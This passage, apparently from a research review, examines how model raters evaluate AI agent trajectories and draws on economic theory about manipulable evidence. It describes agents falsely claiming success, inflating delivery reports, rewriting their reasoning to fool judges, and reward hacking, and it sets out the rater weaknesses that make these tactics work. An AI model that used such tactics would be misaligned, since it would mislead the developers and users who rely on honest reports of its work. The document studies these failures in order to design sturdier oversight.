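Raters also have to use the opportunity to check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had models judge solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic's comments. In three of five pairings of models, the critic's comments reduced the share of wrong solutions that raters accepted by 7–10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the rater at recognising wrong solutions, and the rater checked its objections, for instance by running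 through a suggested counterexample. In the other two, the critic was no better than the rater, and the rater mostly summarised the critic's comments and checked the solution less often than it did without them. All the raters were models, but people with many reports to review could easily do the same.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses human checks by how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The chance of catching a falsehood also depends on who chooses which claims to check. Suppose an agent's report contains 20 claims, four of them false, and checking a false claim exposes it 90% of the time after allowing for both kinds of error. A rater who checks five claims at random has about a 67% chance of catching at least one falsehood. That chance falls to zero if the agent provides links for five true claims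 and the rater checks only those.

Checking a report's claims, however many times, won't reveal what the agent left out. The chatbot that hid the cheaper dishwasher could have written an accurate report on the one it sold. A second agent working for a rival shop would have a reason to mention the cheaper model, and the customer wouldn't have to trust that agent because they could open the listing and see the price.

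## Model raters that read whole trajectories

An agent that works for hours may leave hundreds of screenshots and thousands of lines of output, so the rater that reads them is often a second model. The agent writes some of what this rater reads and influences most of the rest.

| What the rater may receive | Who produces it | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | The user or developer | Usually not at all |
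| Rubric | A developer or another model | Only if the rubric's author sees the run first |
| Actions, such as clicks and commands | The agent, though software records them | By choosing what to do |
| Screenshots and page text | The browser or operating system | By choosing which pages to open or changing what they show |
| Tool output, such as test results | The tool | By choosing which tools to run, and on what |
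| Reasoning before each action | The agent | By writing it |
| Final summary | The agent | By writing it |

### How often raters accept failed runs

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of web agents doing tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating IT schedules for *AgentRewardBench*. Experts and 12 model raters judged whether each run had succeeded. No model rater's *precision*, the share of the runs it accepted that experts had also judged successful, was above 70%. The best rater, GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and accepted 83% of the real successes. If a developer had trained an agent on the runs GPT-4o accepted, about three in ten of the training examples would have been failures.

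The benchmarks' own hand-written rules had higher precision (84%) but recognised only 56% of the successes. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent replied with a full sentence instead of just the park's name.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared two existing raters with their own, the Universal Verifier. They ran the existing raters with their original models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and again with the newer GPT-5.2. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for 140 runs that the researchers' own experts labelled, and the second is for 106 runs that outside annotators labelled.

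| Rater | What it sees besides the task | Failures accepted, original model | Failures accepted, GPT-5.2 | Successes rejected, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | All screenshots or the last 30, final answer | 45% / 60% | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | The most relevant screenshots, all actions | 22% / 40% | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | Rubric, the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, all actions, final answer | – | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

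The newer model accepted far fewer failures but also rejected more successes. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager and WebJudge accepted failures at similar rates, although one reads the agent's final answer and the other reads its actions instead. The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failures with the same model, so its design must also help. It writes the rubric before seeing the run, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in a single step tends to invent criteria that suit what the agent did. It then finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims.

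The 1% figure is probably too low, since the designers refined the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments on those same 140 runs. The 8% figure from outside annotators is a fairer estimate.

Other recent results are also much better than those from 2025. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), a collection of tasks in 16 applications, people rechecked 480 runs that a model rater had accepted. They judged 475 to be full successes and five to be partial successes. But studies define success differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts behind AgentRewardBench had labelled successful, and counted eight as failures.

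Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a rater accepts 70% of successes and 1% of failures. If half of all runs succeed, about 99% of the runs it accepts are successes. If only 1% of runs succeed because the task is hard, that share falls to 41%, so most of the runs that training reinforces are failures. A rater that works well on routine tasks can therefore be unsuitable for training an agent on tasks it can barely do.

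### What each input adds

Lù and colleagues varied what a smaller rater, GPT-4o mini, saw of the end of a run: a screenshot, the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its contents, of the kind screen readers use), both or neither.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Share of successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
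| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

They conclude that the extra information distracted the rater, since precision was lower with both inputs than with the screenshot alone. This evidence is weak because the difference is 2.4 percentage points for one small model, and the rater with both inputs also accepted more of the real successes. The more striking result is that no version of the final page improved precision much over showing none.

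Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found a much larger effect. The study took correct runs at a simulated support desk and added one fault to each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a rater that saw only the customer's request and the final reply had no way to detect them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs equally often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

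This is strong evidence that a rater needs to see an agent's steps to catch faults in them. It also shows why a study should report how often a rater flags good runs as well as bad ones. But the test was easy, with scripted runs and one planted fault in each.

Raters did much worse on failures that arose naturally. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied *false success*, where an agent says it has finished a task but the system's records show otherwise. On a customer-service benchmark, false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. None of the five models used as raters scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false successes from real ones, whatever their instructions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

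The raters sometimes did better with less material. Removing the agent's closing message improved the scores of four of the five raters, and raised the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.58 to 0.64. Removing everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tools' output, helped three raters and hurt two. When given the full task specification, which even the agent hadn't seen, the best of the three raters tested scored only 0.63.

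Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *AJ-Bench* that no input was best for every type of task. Their raters did best on word-processing tasks with screenshots, and on spreadsheet tasks with both screenshots and accessibility trees. For presentations, adding screenshots to the accessibility tree made little difference.

More context helps when it includes the fact that shows whether the agent succeeded and the rater can find that fact, but it can do harm when the added context is the agent's own account of what happened.

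### Taking the agent's word for it

In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one, and the rater agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded. The rater repeated this claim in its explanation and marked the run as successful.

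Advani measured how much the agent's tone matters by comparing false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admits that it couldn't finish. Neither kind of run completed the task, but in 70–82% of comparisons the raters judged the honest run more likely to have failed. If these verdicts were used as rewards, an agent that had failed would usually get a higher reward for claiming success than for admitting the failure.

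Length may have a similar effect. On a second benchmark, where agents leave no closing message, the raters saw only a list of the calls each agent had made to other software. Advani concludes that the raters treated longer, more complex lists as a sign of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for false successes over honest failures grew when it also had the task instructions, and grew further with a checklist warning that reading data can't complete a task that requires changing it.

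*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions and observations the same could raise raters' false-acceptance rates by up to 90%.

One remedy is to withhold the agent's reasoning or give it no weight. The rater in *EVIDENT* (2026) first lists what the screenshots show, and may not count the agent's thoughts as evidence unless the same information is visible on the screen. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model summarises the agent's reasoning and leaves out its plans and interpretations. But the summary keeps the agent's descriptions of the screen, and the agent that opened the wrong product had described the screen incorrectly. The rater can catch such an error only by looking at the screenshot.

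### A preference for their own work

A model rater may also favour work that the same model produced. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this self-preference and sometimes increased it.

The bias can be small, though. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters rate the same stories. A rater's character changed its scores, but raters only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Stories are very different from agent trajectories, where a rater that shares the agent's habits might also overlook the same mistakes. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a rater from another model family, but this won't remove a bias that both families share, such as favouring confident summaries.

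### Raters that run their own checks

Some raters don't have to rely on the record, because they can open files, query a database, search the web or run a program before they decide. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the name for raters that reach a verdict through such explicit checks.

Shi and colleagues tested what such checks add, using 516 trajectories from web searches, file and database work, and office software. They restored each file, database and office task to the state the agent left it in and let the rater investigate. They scored the rater with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision with the share of successful trajectories the rater accepted.

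| Rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

If half the runs had succeeded, a rater that accepted everything would have scored 67, so these two models were of little use without tools. Tools added 18 to 31 points to GPT-5-mini's score on office documents, where a detail may be hard to see in the record, but only two points on databases. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 take more turns to investigate also helped, but extra reasoning didn't reliably help either model. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with them.

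Checking everything is slow, so Cui and colleagues' rater works in stages. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the software itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to verify that an agent bought a book.

They argue that checking a task is easier than doing it. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 56% as an agent but gave the right verdict 83% of the time as a rater, in fewer steps. On Android phone tasks, the figures were 62% and 93%. These comparisons overstate the rater's advantage, because a rater can guess a yes-or-no verdict correctly but an agent can hardly ever complete a task by luck.

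A rater can also find the right evidence and then ignore it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four raters that could use tools a false note about the result of an earlier review. In practice, raters often receive notes about earlier reviews from people or from cheaper models that screen the runs first. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. Without the note, the rater confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the run. With a note that an expert had found some requirements unmet, it again confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the run.

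Across five sets of tasks, the note reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. A panel of three models, including one of the two Claude raters, compared the raters' behaviour with and without the note. In 67–75% of the two Claude raters' harmful reversals, the rater investigated as before and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. The two open-weight raters more often stopped early or made up evidence.

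The Claude raters were also more likely to give in on runs where they investigated for longer. They may have spent longer on the harder cases, so this doesn't show that investigating made them worse, but it does suggest that telling them to investigate more wouldn't be enough.

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. It also cut helpful reversals, where a note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%. The notes in this experiment didn't come from the agent being rated, so the results don't show how much these raters would defer to an agent's own report.

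### Compared with human raters

People are an imperfect standard because they disagree with each other. Two experts agreed on 89% of the runs they both labelled for AgentRewardBench. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.53 and 0.57 among their outside annotators, and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and those annotators. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a similar result for raters who had to identify the errors in an agent's run. On decisions where the raters had the same evidence, a model agreed with people 87% of the time and people agreed with each other 85% of the time.

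A model can examine every screenshot of every run, so it can catch problems that people miss. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 17% of their verdicts on whether the user's goal had been met. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the annotators read about a problem they had missed. In some cases they may have just deferred to the model, since people also accept persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

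Copies of one model share weaknesses. If 100 people rate a run, some may distrust a confident summary that fools the others. Asking one model 100 times and taking a majority vote removes random errors, but not a tendency to be fooled by confident summaries. Using different models can help expose such errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently label 150 trajectories. The models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74. People then reviewed all 74, plus 30 on which the models agreed. Reviewing those 30 could reveal mistakes that both models made.

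A model rater is also cheap enough to use millions of times in training, so an agent has far more chances to find its weaknesses than it would with a team of people. If one run in 10,000 contains a mistake that the rater always rewards, a test on 480 runs will probably miss it, but reinforcement learning can make that mistake common. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI rater will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits the finding that later versions of o3 sided more with their rater.

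In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) tried four kinds of reward for coding agents, including automated tests, rubrics and a rater that is itself an agent. Well-designed checks suppressed reward hacking and improved the agents' work. But the team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent becomes more capable, so developers have to keep improving the rater along with the agent.

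## How much weight to give evidence an agent can influence

A classic theorem shows that extra evidence, such as a log, quotation or delivery report, can't hurt a rater who reasons well, because the rater can always ignore it. This holds as long as the evidence stays the same however the rater uses it. But training changes an agent's evidence in response to the ratings, so a rater may do better by deciding in advance to give the evidence less weight than it seems to deserve.

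### Why free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker

Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, and a rater gains 1 by accepting a success, loses 1 by accepting a failure and gets 0 by rejecting a run. Without further information, the rater can do no better than 0 on average. If the rater also sees a log that shows success for 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, accepting only the runs whose log shows success earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 per run. The rater could have ignored a useless log and still got 0. As Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out, this is why information never has negative value for someone who maximises expected utility.

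David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved that one source of information is better than another for every possible decision whenever someone could produce the worse source from the better one by adding noise, which economists call *garbling*. For example, anyone with the log could write a summary that reverses the log's verdict 25% of the time, but nobody could recover the log from that summary. The summary would report success for 70% of the successes and 35% of the failures, so it would be worth only 0.175 per run.

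*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse for a finite number of possibilities, that if one source isn't a garbling of another, it does better than the other for some decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the resulting ranking is only partial. For example, a screenshot and a text outline of the same page each contain details the other lacks, so neither is better for every purpose. This fits the finding that no single input suited model raters on every type of office task.

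The theorem assumes that the log is equally accurate however the rater uses it. If ratings depend on the log, training may teach the agent to make its failures look good. Once 90% of the failures have a good log, the log no longer helps the rater. Once all of them do, a rater who still trusts it gets 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, which is worse than having no log. A rater who notices can ignore the log again, but the work the agent skipped in order to doctor it will still be undone.

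### An assistant with the same goals

The theorem might fail whenever someone else controls the information, or only when that party has different goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user but may not know what they are.

In one example, a user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, some of which won't work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only delete entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so whatever the user picks will work.

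Deleting an entry from a list normally leaves the user with less information, since anyone with the full list could delete entries at random. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant and a user with the same goals can always do as well as possible with an assistant policy that, as a whole, withholds no information. The assistant also doesn't need to delete any entries if it can message the user freely or knows nothing the user doesn't. The classic theorem therefore extends to shared goals, at least for partners who coordinate perfectly.

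Users who make mistakes can be better off with less information. Suppose a user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so the user values that one at the average, 4. If the user chooses by the logistic formula that reward models use, they get 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The user does worse with the manual because they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when it shows a difference of only 1.

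In a simulated choice among five products, hiding products could only do harm if the assistant knew nothing the user didn't. The more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide, though hiding too many wasted the user's own knowledge. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five.

An omission is therefore not enough to show that an agent has bad goals. A rater can interpret an omission correctly only if they know the agent's policy, or its starting policy and how that policy changes. Raters rarely know either during training.

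### Evidence that gets worse the more it counts

An agent trained on ratings gains from a high rating whether or not it deserves one. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem for lenders, search engines and colleges, which judge borrowers, websites and students who try to look better than they are. Their model also applies to a rater who reads agents' delivery reports.

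Let q be the true quality of an agent's work and g its skill at inflating its report. The two are independent, and each has variance 1. The rater gives the report weight β, so each unit of inflation raises the rating by β. If inflating by b takes effort b²/(2g), the agent stops when the effort needed for another unit, b/g, reaches β. The report therefore shows q + βg, so doubling the weight doubles the inflation.

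The rater knows the average inflation and subtracts it, so exaggeration would do no harm if every agent exaggerated equally. The trouble is that the rater can't tell an agent that works well from one that exaggerates well. With q and g measured from their averages, the rating is β(q + βg), which differs from q by β²g − (1 − β)q. The mean squared error is therefore

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term comes from giving too little credit for real quality, and the second from inflation that gets into the rating. The total error can also be split into what the report no longer reveals about quality and what the rater loses by using the report badly:

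| Weight (β) | Error from lost information | Error from poor use of the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the report) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best weight fixed in advance) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (adjust afterwards) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (full weight) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Giving a report full weight is as bad as ignoring it. If a rater starts at full weight and compares the reports with the truth, half of the variation in the reports turns out to be inflation, so the best weight for those reports is 0.5. When the rater switches to 0.5, agents inflate less, and the best weight for the new reports is 0.8. Repeating the process gives 0.61, then 0.73. If the current weight is β, the best weight for the resulting reports is 1/(1 + β²). The two are equal at about 0.68, where the weight settles.

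At that point the rater has no reason, based on the data, to change anything, but a weight of 0.59 would still be better. Because the rater is already making the best use of the reports, lowering the weight slightly hardly worsens that use, and it makes the reports more informative by reducing inflation.

Sticking to 0.59 is difficult because, once the agents have written their reports under that weight, the best weight to use is 0.74, which lowers the error to 0.258. But once agents expect the rater to switch, they inflate their reports more, and the rater ends up back at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend committing to a weight that will later look too low.

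Here committing to a fixed weight reduces the error by only 9%, much less than abandoning full weight does. Full weight is more dangerous when reports are easier to inflate. With ten times as much inflation at every weight, the rater who adjusts afterwards settles at a weight of 0.2, with an error of 0.80, and the best fixed weight is 0.16, with an error of 0.77. Full weight gives an error of 100, a hundred times the error from ignoring the reports.

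A rater with several kinds of evidence should more heavily discount the kinds that are easier to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest, for example, that a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

### Seeing results and seeing actions

The economics of pay seems to support the opposite advice. Under the *informativeness principle*, a contract should use every signal that reveals something about a worker's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field.

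The principle comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), which proved that a signal can make both employer and worker better off exactly when it adds to what the result already reveals about effort, even if the signal is very noisy. Suppose a repairman earns more the longer a machine keeps running. If the employer can tell that a part outside the repairman's control failed, they can avoid punishing him for bad luck. Similarly, a customer might forgive the shop's chatbot if they knew that the courier had dropped the television. The principle is also linked to Blackwell's ranking. According to *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), earlier work showed that a more informative source in Blackwell's sense lowers the cost of the conflict between employer and worker.

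The principle doesn't contradict Frankel and Kartik's result, because the repairman chooses only how hard to work on the machine and can't put effort into faking the signal. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a move from such narrow models to ones where employees have several tasks. In those models, rewarding a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the others.

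Even genuine information can hurt if it makes an agent act to impress the rater. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes seeing what an expert did from seeing how it turned out. Its main example can be adapted to agents that check programs for bugs. In this version, half of all programs have a bug, and half of the agents are good. A good agent always spots a bug when there is one but guesses when there isn't, and a bad agent always guesses. Every agent wants the rater to think it is good.

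If the rater learns only whether each verdict was right, agents do best by reporting what they found, and 5/8 of the verdicts are right. If the rater also sees the verdicts, honest reporting breaks down. Suppose agents were still reporting honestly:

| What the program contained | Chance that an agent saying "bug" is good | Chance that an agent saying "no bug" is good |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | 2/3 | 0 |
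| No bug | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Saying "bug" never makes an agent look worse and sometimes makes it look better, so agents that found nothing start saying it too. At best half the verdicts are then right, and the rater learns nothing about which agents are good. The rater would do better to commit to not looking at the verdicts.

Prat also describes a model by Prendergast in which workers slant their reports towards what they think the boss already believes, which resembles sycophancy in chatbots. The boss may then prefer to make pay independent of the report, so that workers report honestly but make minimal effort. This suggests that removing a chatbot's reward for agreement may also reduce its effort.

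In Prat's model, a rater who sees more of the consequences can usually see more of the actions without harm, because an agent that acts for show risks a visible failure. Evidence from outside the model is thin. Prat cites a finding that American pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. The difference fits the theory but could have other causes.

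Prat's advice looks like the reverse of MONA, which shows raters the action and hides the outcome. Prat's advice is for an expert who can't alter the consequences but can choose an action that looks clever. MONA is for agents that can alter the consequences, and it leaves open the risk that a single action looks better than it is. A coding agent that writes both the program and its tests can make its code look clever and also influence the test results, so hiding only the action or only the outcome won't be enough.

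### What is different about training an AI

The agents in these models know how the rater will judge them and choose the response that serves them best. An AI in training discovers tricks by trial and error, so its reports may stay reliable for a while and then get worse. A weight based on data from early in training will eventually be too high.

Inflating the evidence also has a downside for the agent in Frankel and Kartik's model, but a language model can write "all tests pass" almost as easily as "two tests fail". If the report were the language model's only source of reward, giving it less weight would shrink every reward in proportion, and lying would still earn the most. A lower weight helps only if something else counteracts the incentive to lie, such as an independent check or the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

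For example, suppose a model exaggerates 1% of its reports before training, and that training with the drift penalty multiplies the odds of exaggeration by exp(3) when the report has full weight. The exaggeration rate then rises to 17%. At half weight, training multiplies the odds by only exp(1.5), and the rate rises to 4%. But if the reward for good work comes through the same report, halving the weight also weakens the incentive to do good work.

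Contract theory also assumes that workers dislike risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so an AI agent is closer to being indifferent to risk than most employees are. Information about luck still helps in training, but only because it makes the ratings less noisy.

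The largest difference may be that Frankel and Kartik's rater wants accurate ratings, while a developer wants ratings that produce a good agent. Frankel and Kartik note that their result could reverse if the rater also benefits from the effort that the evidence encourages. For instance, tests encourage an agent to write working code as well as to game the tests, so a developer might reasonably give them more weight than if accurate ratings were the only goal.

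### Design choices and their costs

A developer can commit to a weight by writing it into the training code before the agent sees it. In the delivery-report example, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 adds 0.031 to the error because the reports are underused, but removes 0.060 because the agent inflates them less. The hard part is knowing how easy the reports are to inflate. The developer could find out by training disposable agents at several weights and comparing their reports with the truth.

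Developers can commit to a weight and still replace weak checks with stronger ones. They will have to, because Alibaba's Qwen Team found that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve. But they should not give a report more weight because it has been reliable so far, since it may have been reliable only because it counted for little.

Independent measurement reduces the inflation itself. If it halved inflation at every weight in the example, the smallest possible error would fall from 0.289 to 0.141. Even a rater who adjusted afterwards would have an error of 0.152, so better measurement helps much more here than commitment does. The shop, for instance, could get the delivery record from the courier instead of the assistant. Independent checks take money and time, and they can still miss what matters, such as a cheaper television that would have been just as good.

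Developers who can't check everything can check at random. Holmström notes that if checks are perfectly accurate and penalties are high enough, even a tiny chance of being checked can make a worker behave. Suppose a false delivery report raises the assistant's rating by 0.6, and an audit catches a false report 90% of the time. If the penalty is four points, the full range of a five-point scale, the shop has to audit more than one report in six so that lying loses the assistant points on average. With a penalty of 40 points, just over one in 60 is enough.

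Those figures are for an agent that understands the odds, but an agent in training has to experience the penalty to learn from it. If it lies in 1% of its reports and the shop audits one report in 60, only about three runs in 20,000 will end in a penalty. Such rare, heavy penalties could also make training unstable, and the agent might learn to recognise audits or to tell lies that pass them.

Developers also have to audit runs that appear successful. Holmström suggests that an employer could save money by investigating only after a bad result. That works if results are genuine, but an agent that fakes success would never face an investigation.

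Finally, developers can use outcomes to check the raters but not to reward the agent. The shop could compare its raters' forecasts with later returns, then retrain or replace the raters who forecast badly, without changing the reward for any chat they had already rated. As with MONA, the drawback is that the assistant won't learn good strategies that its raters don't understand.

Outcomes can still affect the agent's reward indirectly. If the shop checks its raters against customer ratings that the assistant has inflated with glowing delivery reports, the raters will learn to approve the assistant's requests to write those reports. The shop can prevent this by checking the raters against outcomes it has measured independently. That may be practical, because finding out which raters forecast well takes far fewer outcomes than rewarding every run.
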